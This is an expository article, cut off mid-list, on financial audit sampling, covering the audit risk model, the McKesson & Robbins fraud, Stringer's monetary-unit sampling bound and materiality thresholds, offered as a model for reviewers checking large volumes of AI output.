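# Audit sampling and materiality thresholds as a model for checking AI work

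## How auditors judge accounts they cannot recheck in full

In a financial audit, accountants who are independent of an organisation examine its accounts and give a written opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, and its auditors look at only a small part of them. They work out where errors are most likely, check samples of entries against outside evidence, compare totals with the figures they would expect, and tolerate errors too small to matter to a reader. People who answer for the work of AI systems now have a similar problem, because these systems can produce code or documents faster than anyone can read them. Auditors have judged accounts from partial checks since at least the 1930s, and they have left a detailed record of their failures.

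The auditee is the party whose work the auditor checks. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what they should report, whether error or fraud caused it. It is material if its size or nature would influence a reasonable user's decision, and auditors set a monetary threshold for materiality when they plan their tests.

### What the auditor promises

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024), which covers the auditor's general duties, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning a high level of assurance but not certainty. An auditor who cannot collect enough evidence to reach that level must disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

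Management prepares the accounts and remains responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion. That opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so it does not guarantee that any single entry is correct, and it does not cover errors below the materiality threshold. A clean opinion does not rule out fraud either, because people who falsify accounts usually take care with the supporting documents too. The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, which the 2024 standard replaced, attributed the lack of certainty to the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud.

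### Assertions and the direction of a test

When managers present accounts they make a set of claims, most of them unspoken. Auditors call these claims assertions, and the PCAOB, in *AS 1105*, sorts them into five categories:

- existence or occurrence: the recorded asset is there, the recorded sale took place;
- completeness: nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing;
- valuation or allocation: the amounts are right;
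- rights and obligations: the company holds the rights to its assets and owes its liabilities;
- presentation and disclosure: the accounts classify and describe things properly.

Auditors gather evidence on these claims in two ways. Tests of controls examine the company's safeguards, such as a rule that a second person must approve every payment. Substantive tests examine the reported figures. These are either tests of details, in which the auditor checks individual entries, or analytical procedures, in which the auditor compares a reported figure with an expectation based on other data.

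The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example of a test of controls. An auditor who will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5 percent in a control examines 60 cases. If she finds no failures, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may have to conclude that the risk is too high. Finding no failures is strong evidence because, if the control failed in 5 percent of cases, the chance of seeing none in 60 random cases would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent.

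That reasoning works only if the auditor can generalise from the sample, so every item in the population (the full set she wants to draw a conclusion about) must have a chance of selection. Auditors also pick items by hand because they look odd or are large, which is often sensible, but the PCAOB does not let them project the results to the rest. They can project from a proper sample. For example, an auditor who takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 can estimate the overstatement in the whole list at $60,000. A separate calculation shows how far the true figure might lie above that estimate.

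The right population to sample depends on the assertion being tested. To check whether a company has invented sales, the auditor samples sales recorded in the ledger and looks for the order, shipping document and payment behind each one. An invented sale is in the ledger, so the sample can catch it. Items the company left out won't be in any sample of ledger entries, however large, so the auditor has to sample from another source and check whether those items appear in the ledger. The PCAOB suggests using shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, and payments made after the year-end to find unrecorded debts to suppliers.

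### The audit risk model

How much testing is enough? Auditors reason about this with three risks, which the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an assertion to a material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it too. In the usual formulation the three multiply:

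audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk here is the chance of giving a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The auditor decides how much of it to accept, assesses inherent risk and control risk, and solves for detection risk. Suppose she accepts an audit risk of 5 percent. She cautiously sets inherent risk at 100 percent, and she sets control risk at 50 percent because her tests suggest the controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time. Then 0.05 = 1.00 × 0.50 × detection risk, so detection risk can be at most 10 percent. If she had found the controls worthless, it could be at most 5 percent, and she would need to test more.

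In an appendix to its sampling standard the PCAOB splits detection risk in two. One part is the risk that analytical procedures and other substantive tests miss the misstatement (AP). The other is the risk that the test of details then misses it as well (TD). The relation becomes AR = IR × CR × AP × TD, and the auditor solves for TD. With audit risk at 5 percent and inherent risk at 100 percent, the appendix gives these values for TD:

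| Control risk | AP 10% | AP 30% | AP 50% | AP 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no test needed | no test needed | no test needed | 50% |
| 30% | no test needed | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | no test needed | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The row for 50 percent continues the example. Without analytical procedures (AP at 100 percent), the test of details may carry a 10 percent risk of missing a material misstatement. If the auditor believes her analytical procedures would miss one only 30 percent of the time, the test of details may carry a 33 percent risk, so she can test fewer items. If a material misstatement would show up as errors in 5 percent of items, a sample of 45 items with no errors is enough for a 10 percent risk, and 22 are enough for 33 percent. Where the table has "no test needed", the other factors already multiply to 5 percent or less, and according to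 the appendix the auditor may not need to look at individual items at all.

An auditor has to estimate these percentages by judgement, because she has no table showing how often this company's controls fail. Multiplying the percentages can make her judgement look more exact than it is. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), researchers and practitioners also object to the multiplication because it suggests that the factors are independent. Many of these critics argue that the factors depend on one another, and that ignoring this can bias the estimate of audit risk.

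A hypothetical example shows how large the bias can be. An auditor puts inherent risk and control risk at 50 percent each. Their product is 25 percent, so to keep audit risk at 5 percent she accepts a detection risk of 20 percent. But suppose the most likely source of a misstatement is a chief executive who can also override the controls. Then the controls fail to stop nearly every misstatement that occurs. The chance that a misstatement occurs and gets past them is close to 50 percent, and the true audit risk is about 10 percent, twice what she intended.

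The multiplication is sound if each factor is the chance of failure given that the earlier defences have already failed. The PCAOB defines AP and TD this way, although it also calls the risks "independent" in its comment on the table. The reliability of the result therefore depends heavily on whether auditors think conditionally in practice. Dusenbury, an accounting professor at Florida State University, found with his co-authors in 2000 that auditors in their study took their earlier risk assessment into account when they made the next one. He concluded that auditors need not automatically set inherent risk at the maximum as a safety margin. The finding doesn't show whether the auditors' percentages are close to the true risks.

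The usual defence of the model is that it is an aid to planning. The PCAOB writes that it does not intend the model as a formula covering every relevant factor, only that some auditors find it useful for setting risk levels. It also says that if a sample turns up more errors than the risk assessments implied, the auditor should revise those assessments and consider changing the tests based on them. This defence is reasonable, but it is weak where the table calls for no test. An auditor who is too optimistic about the controls takes a smaller sample, or none, and so gives up some of the evidence that would have shown her the mistake.

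### Two ways for a sample to mislead

Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of every item. Non-sampling risk is the chance that the checker examines a wrong item and fails to see that it is wrong; the PCAOB also counts the choice of a procedure that could never have revealed the error. (An amended version of its paragraph on the subject takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

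If an auditor draws 60 invoices at random from a ledger of many thousands in which 5 percent are false, there is about a 5 percent chance that she draws no false ones and wrongly concludes that the ledger is clean. This is sampling risk, and she can reduce it by drawing more invoices. If the forgeries are good and she recognises only half of those she sees, the effective rate of false invoices falls to 2.5 percent, and the chance that she notices none rises to 0.975^60, or about 22 percent. Checking every invoice would eliminate the sampling risk, but she would still pass half of the false ones.

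The standard formulas cover only sampling risk. In a footnote to its appendix, the PCAOB assumes that the audit firm's planning, supervision and quality control make non-sampling risk negligible. Whether that is true depends on the checker, and cannot be determined from the sample.

### McKesson & Robbins

American auditors learned this lesson from a fraud that came to light in December 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The company's accounts for 1937 showed assets of more than $87 million, about $19 million of which did not exist. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, held hearings and published its conclusions in December 1940; they are in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud.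 He and three brothers, two of them also company officials under false names, faked a foreign trade in crude drugs. McKesson supposedly bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses, and sold them abroad through an agent. A Montreal banking firm supposedly handled the money. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were fictitious or fronts.

The American Institute of Accountants (1939), then the profession's national body, summarised the testimony in a letter to its members. The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., spent 21,000 hours on the audit for 1937. They compared customers' balances with invoices and shipping advices, and inventory prices with trade journals. They tested from ledger to document, which is the right direction for finding invented items. But the conspirators had forged the documents too, so even a sample ten times as large would only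 have turned up more forgeries that looked in order.

The auditors had not looked at the stock or written to the customers. *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999) recounts that they had agreed to leave out both steps when they took on the audit in 1924. They asked the president about writing to customers, and he asked them not to. The customers' accounts seemed to be in excellent condition anyway, with no bad debts in the foreign drug trade.

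The SEC found that the work on cash, receivables and stock largely followed the accepted practice of the day, though it faulted the auditors for their review of internal controls and for not asking the employees who had counted the stock. It also found that about 97 percent of the auditors' time had gone to the parts of the business without the fraud. Of the 21,000 hours, that leaves roughly 600 for the units that held some 30 percent of the reported assets and all the invented ones.

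The profession changed its rules within a year, as the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) document. From 1939 auditors were to attend the counting of stock and obtain confirmations (replies sent directly to the auditor by a third party) from debtors, wherever this was practicable and reasonable. Letters to customers would probably have exposed Coster, since the foreign firms named as buyers were real and had done no such business with McKesson. But confirmations can be forged. The auditors had received confirmations of the stock by post, apparently from the five suppliers, and those too appear to have been forgeries. The SEC concluded that auditors must establish the reliability of such unknown agents by completely independent methods.

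The American Institute of Accountants did not ask auditors to check everything. It wrote that to rule out all fraud, an auditor would have to examine every transaction in detail, which most businesses could not afford and which would cost far more than the benefit justified. The PCAOB still justifies sampling this way. The auditor weighs the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do, and if the harm would be too great, the only alternative is to examine everything.

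AI systems now produce more work than anyone has time to check, and the gap widens as the systems get faster. People who used to read such work in full therefore face the same choice as auditors about how much to check. Sampling is attractive because, as the PCAOB notes, population size has virtually no effect on the sample size needed unless the population is very small. Sixty outputs drawn at random give about as good an estimate of the error rate among ten million outputs as among ten thousand, provided that the reviewer can recognise a wrong one.

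## Monetary-unit sampling and how its bound is computed

An auditor needs an upper limit, in dollars, on an account's misstatement to compare it with a materiality threshold. An error rate isn't enough, because if 2 percent of a company's invoices are wrong, the total may be off by a few hundred dollars or by several million, depending on which invoices are wrong and by how much. In monetary-unit sampling, every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, so large items are selected more often than small ones. The auditor then uses the errors she finds to calculate the limit, called the upper bound, which is the largest total misstatement consistent with the sample at a stated confidence level.

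### Kenneth Stringer's sampling plan

In the 1950s, American auditors mostly decided by judgement how many items to test, and their judgements differed. In 1955 their professional institute published a study in which eight accountants planned the audit of the same imaginary company. Stoker (1971), in *Using statistics in auditing*, reports that the accountants proposed writing to between 30 and 60 percent of the customers and counting between 5 and 60 percent of the stock by value.

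Stoker worked for Haskins & Sells, the accounting firm whose partner Kenneth Stringer devised an alternative. In *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*, Stringer (1972) traced his interest to a January 1954 journal article, which convinced him that statistics offered the most rational way to decide how much to test. By Stoker's account, Stringer began studying existing sampling plans in autumn 1958 and found that they did not meet all of an auditor's objectives. The firm hired Frederick Stephan, a sampling expert at Princeton University, to work with him. The firm then tried their plan on real audits for two years, while its lawyers, a second statistician and five partners with no special mathematical background reviewed it. Tucker (1994), who studied Stringer's research, dates the firm's adoption of the plan to 1962. That same year, a committee of the professional institute, by then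 renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), declared that auditing standards permitted statistical sampling.

### Why ordinary estimates fail on a nearly clean ledger

Survey statisticians already knew how to estimate a total from a random sample. Suppose an auditor draws 100 customer balances at random and establishes the correct figure for each. In mean-per-unit estimation, she averages the 100 correct figures and multiplies by the number of customers. In difference estimation, she averages the differences between the recorded and correct figures and multiplies by the same number. Both methods work well on many populations but badly on a ledger where nearly every item is right.

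Because customers' balances vary so much, a mean-per-unit estimate depends heavily on which customers are in the sample. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review by the US National Research Council, reports simulations that Neter and Loebbecke published in 1975, using ledgers built from real audit data. With samples of 100, the typical error of the estimate was between 18 and 36 percent of the account's total, which is far too large to detect a misstatement of a few percent. Stringer had a more basic objection, which he presented to the American Statistical Association in 1963. Even if a ledger contains no errors, different samples produce different estimates, most of which disagree with the books. He argued that an auditor should reach the same evaluation from every sample without errors.

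Difference estimation avoids this, because a sample without errors always gives an estimated misstatement of zero. But it also gives a margin of error of zero, because the method infers the margin from how much the differences vary, and here they don't. After looking at 100 balances, the auditor would have to report with complete certainty that the account is right. With one or two errors in the sample, the margin is usually still much too small. In simulations described in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, intervals meant to contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time did so only about 30 percent of the time in two of the ledgers when 0.5 percent of items were wrong.

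The upper limit becomes more reliable as samples grow, but slowly. The same review gives results from Frost and Tamura (1987), who simulated ledgers in which 1 percent of items were overstated. The true misstatement should have exceeded the upper limit in 2.5 percent of samples. It did so in 48.5 percent of samples of 100 items and 14.4 percent of samples of 800.

Accountants also had a practical objection. A ledger usually has many small items and a few large ones, so a random draw of items consists mostly of small ones. Stoker thought auditors were understandably reluctant to judge a company's finances from such samples. Stringer and Stephan addressed this by drawing dollars instead of items. They addressed the statistical problem by counting wrong dollars instead of using the usual margin of error.

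### Choosing the interval and the dollars

Suppose a company's ledger shows that customers owe it $10 million. The auditor will tolerate a misstatement of up to $500,000 in this account, and she wants 95 percent confidence that the account is not overstated by more than that.

To find the sample size, suppose for now that a misstated dollar is wholly false. If the misstatement is exactly $500,000, then 5 percent of the recorded dollars are false. In *n* random draws she would expect to hit λ = 0.05*n* of them. When false dollars are rare, the number she actually hits follows approximately the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of *k* hits is

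P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The probability of no hits is therefore e^(−λ). She wants an account with $500,000 of false dollars to have at most a 5 percent chance of producing a clean sample. Setting e^(−λ) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20, or 2.996, which auditors round to 3.0. This is the zero-error factor for 95 percent confidence. The sample must be large enough that she would expect to hit three false dollars if the misstatement were at the limit. With 5 percent of dollars false, that takes 3.0 / 0.05 = 60 draws. The interval between draws is $10 million / 60, or $166,667, which is also the tolerable misstatement divided by three.

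The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide for the institute's members, describes how to make the selection with an adding machine. The auditor picks a random starting point between $1 and the interval, then adds up the balances one after another. She selects the balance that contains the starting dollar, then the one that contains the dollar $166,667 further on, and so on to the end. If the random start is $43,100, the first few customers might look like this:

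| Customer | Recorded balance | Running total | Selected dollar in this balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $31,000 | $31,000 | |
| B | $11,500 | $42,500 | |
| C | $2,000 | $44,500 | 43,100th |
| D | $95,000 | $139,500 | |
| E | $210,000 | $349,500 | 209,767th |
| F | $18,000 | $367,500 | |
| G | $40,000 | $407,500 | 376,434th |

The auditor can't examine a single dollar of a debt, so she examines the whole balance that contains it. The AICPA guide compares each selected dollar to a hook that snags the balance around it.

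Customer C's balance had a 1.2 percent chance of selection ($2,000 / $166,667), while D's had a 57 percent chance but was not selected. E's balance is larger than the interval, so one of the selected dollars had to fall in it. The auditor therefore examines every item above $166,667 without picking it out by hand. Splitting a large false balance into small ones removes the certainty that it will be examined, though each false dollar keeps its chance of selection. Large items also deserve more attention because, in the audit data that *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* summarises, they were more likely than small items to contain an error.

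The number of customers plays no part in the calculation of the sample size, which is

sample size = 3.0 × recorded total / tolerable misstatement

She would make 60 selections whether the $10 million consisted of 5,000 balances or 5 million, because splitting the same total among more customers does not change the fraction of the dollars that are false. But if she could tolerate only $100,000, she would need 300 selections. If the company doubled in size and the tolerance stayed at $500,000, she would need 120.

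### From taintings to an upper bound

If all the selected balances are correct, the upper bound is 3.0 × $166,667 = $500,000, and the auditor can accept the account. She has found no misstatement, so the entire $500,000 is an allowance for sampling risk.

Now suppose one balance is wrong. The ledger says Customer C owes $2,000, but the correct amount is $1,200, so the debt is overstated by $800. The tainting (the misstated fraction of the recorded value) is 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. Because the selected dollar represents all the dollars in its interval, she applies the same tainting to the whole interval. The projected misstatement is 0.4 × $166,667 = $66,667, which is her best single estimate for the account. It is much larger than the $800 error she found because she checked only a small part of the ledger, and the rest probably contains other errors.

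To get the upper bound, she needs to know how the factor of 3.0 changes when the sample contains errors, which she can also work out from the Poisson distribution. If she hit one wholly false dollar, the factor would be the value of λ at which the chance of one hit or none is 5 percent. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 gives about 4.75. The factor is 6.30 for two hits and 7.76 for three, so the first false dollar adds 1.75, the second 1.55 and the third 1.46.

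Stringer's solution for balances that are only partly wrong was to multiply each addition by a tainting. The auditor ranks the taintings from largest to smallest, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and calculates

upper bound = interval × (3.00 + 1.75t₁ + 1.55t₂ + 1.46t₃ + …)

For customer C this comes to $166,667 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.4), or about $617,000. That exceeds the tolerable $500,000, so she can't accept the account on this evidence. (If she finds an error in an item larger than the interval, such as customer E, she adds the actual error without projecting it, because she has examined all items of that size.)

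An $800 overstatement is enough to hold up the $10 million account because she chose the smallest sample that would support a conclusion if it contained no errors, so any overstatement takes the bound over the limit. She can plan for some errors by taking a larger sample. Under the AICPA guide, she multiplies the misstatement she expects by 1.6, subtracts the result from the tolerable amount, and divides by three to get the sampling interval. If she expects $100,000, the interval is ($500,000 − $160,000) / 3, or $113,333, and she makes about 88 selections. One tainting of 0.4 would then give a bound of about $419,000, and the account would pass.

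She can also extend the sample after seeing the first results. The guide mentions auditors who halve the interval and keep the same starting point, which doubles the number of selections. If the 60 new selections are all correct, the bound falls to $83,333 × 3.7, or about $308,000. An account that should fail gets a second chance to pass this way, so the true risk is a little higher than 5 percent. If all misstated dollars are wholly false and their total is at the limit, the chance of accepting the account at one stage or the other is about 5.7 percent.

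Sometimes the auditor can't examine a selected item because the documents are missing or the customer doesn't reply. Under the PCAOB standard, if treating that item as misstated would change her conclusion, she should consider other ways to check it. In this example, a single missing file matters because counting it as wholly false would raise the bound to 4.75 × $166,667, or about $792,000.

### Whether the bound can be trusted

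Stringer's formula is exact, apart from the Poisson approximation, when every misstated balance is wholly false. He offered no proof for partial errors, and the National Research Council's reviewers could not find even an intuitive explanation of the formula in the auditing literature. However, they found many simulation studies, using real and artificial ledgers, in which the true misstatement stayed below the bound at least as often as the stated confidence level required.

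In many cases the bound covered the true misstatement much more often than its stated confidence level required, which makes it conservative. The zero-error case shows one reason. Suppose the account contains $500,000 of misstatement and every wrong balance has a tainting of 0.4. The wrong balances must then total $1.25 million, or 12.5 percent of the ledger. The auditor would expect to hit 7.5 of them in 60 selections, and the chance of hitting none is about 0.06 percent, compared with the stated risk of 5 percent.

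A conservative bound protects the auditor and people who rely on the accounts, but it costs the auditee money. If the bound is far above the true misstatement, the auditor may demand more tests or an adjustment for an account that was acceptable. Statisticians have therefore looked for tighter bounds. One, based on the multinomial distribution, groups the taintings by size. A 1985 study by Plante, Neter and Leitch found it tighter than Stringer's, with a confidence level close to the nominal 95 percent. But the calculations grew so quickly with the number of errors that in 1978 its inventors could handle at most seven errors on a large computer.

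Mathematicians have since proved part of what the simulations suggested. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, summarise their earlier proof that in large samples the Stringer bound achieves at least its stated confidence if that confidence is 50 percent or more. Below 50 percent, the bound can be too low. For samples of a fixed size, no such general guarantee exists, and they mention a case in which the bound falls short. For *n* selections at 95 percent confidence, the best general result they cite, by Bickel, guarantees coverage of only 0.95 raised to the power *n* + 1, under certain conditions. With 60 selections, that is about 4 percent, which is too low to be useful.

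They recommend a different method for partial errors, which they call "my dollar right or wrong." When the auditor finds a tainting of 0.4, she uses a random number to decide how to count the selected dollar, with a 40 percent chance of wholly false and a 60 percent chance of correct. This method does guarantee the stated confidence for every sample size, and in large samples its actual confidence is closer to the stated one. In the example, she would have a 40 percent chance of a bound of about $792,000 and a 60 percent chance of one of $500,000. The weighted average of the two bounds is $617,000, exactly Stringer's figure, so with a single error his bound can be read as the average result of this method. The drawback is that two auditors with identical evidence could reach opposite conclusions, and an auditee whose account failed because of the random number would have some reason to object.

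The missing proof is a minor concern for an auditor working at 95 percent confidence on an account with few errors. All the simulations, and the theory for large samples, suggest that the bound is conservative.

### Understated and missing items

This calculation covers only overstatement. It assumes that an item's true value lies between zero and its recorded value, so no tainting exceeds 1. That is often reasonable for receivables, the money that customers owe. In the audit data in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, errors in receivables were mostly overstatements. Inventory errors were overstatements and understatements about equally often, while errors in purchases and in debts to suppliers tended to be understatements.

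An understated item has few recorded dollars and so a small chance of selection. In the example, an item recorded at $100,000 when the customer owes $1,000 has a 60 percent chance of selection. An item recorded at $1,000 when the customer owes $100,000 has an equally large error but only a 0.6 percent chance. Even if the auditor selected the understated item, she could not sensibly project its error. The understatement is 99 times the recorded value, and multiplying the $166,667 interval by 99 gives $16.5 million, more than the whole ledger. The AICPA guide therefore limits its calculation to overstatements and tells auditors to consider a separate test where understatement is a serious possibility.

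Items recorded at zero and items the company left out have no chance of selection. Negative balances, such as a credit owed to a customer, have to go into a separate population. Stoker told an audience of internal auditors that once they had verified a company's assets and expenses, omissions were the main thing left to look for in its sales, because each recorded sale had already come under scrutiny through the cash or customer debt it produced. To find omissions, they would need to sample from another source, just as lawyers who use software to discard irrelevant documents need to sample the discarded ones.

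### How firms choose their samples

Haskins & Sells adopted its own plan quickly, and by 1971 Stoker's office was using statistical sampling on virtually every audit. Other firms were slower. Horgan (1994), in *Monetary-unit sampling*, cites a British survey published in 1982 in which 11.8 percent of 136 medium-sized firms used some form of statistical sampling, and one from 1993 in which 43 percent of 61 did. A 1987 study suggested that the use of statistical sampling was falling among the largest British firms over the same period.

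Auditors who preferred judgemental sampling could point out that an experienced auditor knows things about a company that a random draw ignores. Some also thought they would do better in court with an expert witness on professional judgement than with a statistician who would admit to a 5 or 10 percent chance of error. Supporters of statistical sampling thought a court would value a measured risk. Horgan reports that neither British nor American cases had settled the matter.

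An auditor who uses statistics still decides how much misstatement to tolerate, how much confidence she needs and how many errors to expect. The formula only uses those decisions to calculate how many items to test. Stoker argued that choosing this number was the one part of the work where auditors' judgement had proved inconsistent. Stringer similarly defended putting numbers on the reliability of a company's controls. He granted that nobody could do it precisely, but thought it more rational to estimate some elements of the problem and measure the others than to guess at all of them together.

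In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at the head offices of six international firms, including the four largest. The firms split evenly between statistical and nonstatistical methods for tests of controls. For tests of details, four of the six emphasised statistical methods, mainly monetary-unit sampling.

In at least some tests of details, all six firms allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a random device and tries not to follow any pattern. The PCAOB accepts this as a way to obtain a representative sample, but Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that people may struggle to pick without bias, and they point out that any spreadsheet can draw a random sample. Without knowing each item's chance of selection, an auditor can't calculate the sampling risk. Half the firms require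 a somewhat larger sample when auditors choose haphazardly, but this is a poor remedy because auditors who tend to avoid, say, customers with thick files will avoid them in the extra items too.

The firms also vary widely in the confidence they ask of a sample. At the top of the range all six are at or near 95 percent, but at the bottom they go down to between 30 and 63 percent. One respondent explained that 30 percent would be appropriate where inherent and control risk are low and analytical procedures are effective, which is the audit risk model at work. The effect on the amount of testing is large. For the $10 million account, with no errors expected, the Poisson formula gives:

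| Confidence | Zero-error factor | Selections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 60 |
| 90% | 2.31 | 47 |
| 63% | 1.00 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 8 |

Eight clean selections would be weak evidence on their own, because an account with $500,000 of false dollars would produce them about two times in three. The auditor's assurance would come almost entirely from her opinion of the controls and from her analytical procedures. Pap and van Zuijlen also found that, at confidence levels this low, the Stringer bound can be too low in large samples, though their theorem does not cover a sample of eight.

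Sample sizes also vary because firms set expected misstatement differently. Two of the firms often set it to zero, while another sets it at 20 percent of the tolerable amount. The example account would need 60 selections at zero and 88 at 20 percent. Most of the samples the firms described had between 10 and 100 items.

### When auditors leave out the projection

Audit teams go wrong most visibly in the arithmetic after the sample. The PCAOB requires auditors to project the errors they find, and all six firms generally require it too. But one expert in Christensen and colleagues' survey said that teams sometimes skip the projection because the error in the sample looks small, without realising that the projected error plus sampling risk could be material. Another said that most auditors could not redo the projection by hand and did not understand which errors make it large.

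Auditors can also avoid projecting an error by calling it an anomaly, meaning a one-off that is unrepresentative of the rest of the ledger. One of the six firms forbids this. Another estimated that it happens in fewer than half of its samples, and said that teams need not consult anyone outside the audit first. If the auditor projects the $800 error in Customer C's balance, the bound is $617,000 and she can't accept the account. If she decides that a temporary clerk made the mistake and won't have made others, she just adds $800 to the bound for a clean sample. This puts the account $800 over its limit, and she is likely to accept it anyway.

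Some errors really are one-offs, and projecting one of them exaggerates the misstatement. But almost any single error has a plausible explanation, which the client usually supplies, and the errors in the sample are the auditor's only direct evidence about the items she did not examine. If she explains them away one at a time, she can no longer use the sample to draw conclusions about those items, so the firm that forbids the practice has the better rule.

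### How many errors accounts contain

The method suits accounts with few errors, so its usefulness depends on how many errors real accounts contain. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* collects the older evidence, which comes mainly from the files of a large accounting firm. A 1981 study by Johnson, Leitch and Neter found a median error rate of 2.4 percent of items in 55 sets of receivables and 15.4 percent in 26 inventories. The median rates by dollar, the relevant measure here, were 4.0 and 18.6 percent. The researchers had chosen these files because they contained many errors, so typical accounts probably had fewer.

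At an error rate of 4.0 percent, an auditor who makes 60 selections should expect to find 2.4 wrong balances and has only about a 9 percent chance of finding none. If the errors are overstatements with an average tainting of 0.3, the account contains $120,000 of misstatement, well within the tolerable $500,000. Under a plan that expects no errors, she would still fail to accept the account about nine times in ten, so the plan is a poor choice for accounts like these even though it requires fewer selections.

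More recent field data suggest that the problem has eased. In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) examined audit samples from the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that required large listed companies to have their internal controls audited. They found significantly fewer errors, smaller errors and larger samples than earlier research had. Auditors had also become better at evaluating the errors they found. The paper concluded that earlier criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern in most cases. This is plausible for the complaint about conservatism, because when an auditor finds no errors, there are no taintings for Stringer's formula to exaggerate.

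These studies, however, count only the errors auditors detected. Caster, Massey and Wright point out that such research assumes either that few errors went undetected or that the undetected errors resemble the detected ones. For example, a forged invoice that the auditor accepted as genuine enters the data as a correct item.

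## How large an error must be to matter

The formulas for sample size and for the upper bound take the tolerable misstatement as given. The auditor has to choose it before she draws a sample, and she starts from a threshold for the accounts as a whole. For a company with pre-tax income of $20 million, she might set three levels:

| Level | How she sets it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of pre-tax income | $1,000,000 |
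| Working threshold | 75% of overall materiality | $750,000 |
| Listing threshold | 5% of overall materiality | $50,000 |

If the misstatements total more than $1 million, the auditor will not give a clean opinion unless the company corrects them. She plans her tests around $750,000 because she won't find every error, and the other $250,000 leaves room for those she misses. She may set a lower threshold for a single account, such as the $500,000 she tolerated in customers' debts. She does not list errors below $50,000 because she thinks a few of them could not change her conclusion. However, 21 unlisted errors of $49,000 in the same direction would together exceed the $1 million overall materiality.

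Auditing standards require the first two levels and permit the third, but leave the percentages to auditors, who take them from custom and their firms' manuals. Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019), in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, cite a study of those manuals in which six of the eight largest firms expected, suggested or required 5 percent of pre-tax income as overall materiality. The manuals set tolerable misstatement at 50 to 90 percent of overall materiality.

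These choices determine how much work the auditor does, since she can take a smaller sample when she tolerates a larger misstatement. If she doubled overall materiality and everything she derives from it, she would halve her sample sizes.

### The reasonable investor

The percentages are a shortcut for answering a legal question. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a company had left facts out of the document it sent to shareholders before they voted on selling its assets. The US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The Court thought the lower court had set too low a bar by asking only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. As FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*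 recounts, the Court feared that managers worried about liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks that it was holding, and shareholders who sold after the denials sued. The Court weighed both the probability of the merger and its magnitude for the company. A merger is about the largest event a small company can go through, so talks can be material while their outcome is still in doubt. The same reasoning applies to a lawsuit against the company with the $20 million income. A 10 percent chance of losing $30 million could matter to its investors, while a $30,000 repair bill would not, even if it were certain.

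The Court did not tell companies to multiply the two quantities, and it set no cut-off. It also rejected a rule that talks became material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure, though it acknowledged that this rule would be easier to follow.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, adopted a similar test in 1980, based on the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. Some people had urged the FASB to publish numerical guides, but it declined, saying that only someone with all the facts can properly judge whether an error matters.

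### Errors kept under 5 percent

In practice, many auditors and companies treated the rule of thumb as the test. According to Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements*, auditors often agreed to "pass" on correcting errors that came to less than 5 percent of net income. In a 1998 speech, "The Numbers Game", SEC chairman Arthur Levitt accused some companies of deliberately recording errors within a percentage ceiling and then excusing them as too small to matter. A 1999 SEC press release, *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality*, described a growing use of such "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings.

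The SEC's staff answered Levitt's complaint in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), or SAB 99. In their example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4 percent and its earnings per share by 2 cents. Management and the auditor let the errors stand because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". If analysts expected 50 cents a share and the company truly earned 48, the 2-cent overstatement would make the company appear to have met expectations.

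The staff listed nine circumstances that may make a small error material. In six of them, the error hides a change that people are watching for:

- it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- it masks a change in earnings or another trend;
- it affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement or other contract;
- it affects whether the company complies with regulations;
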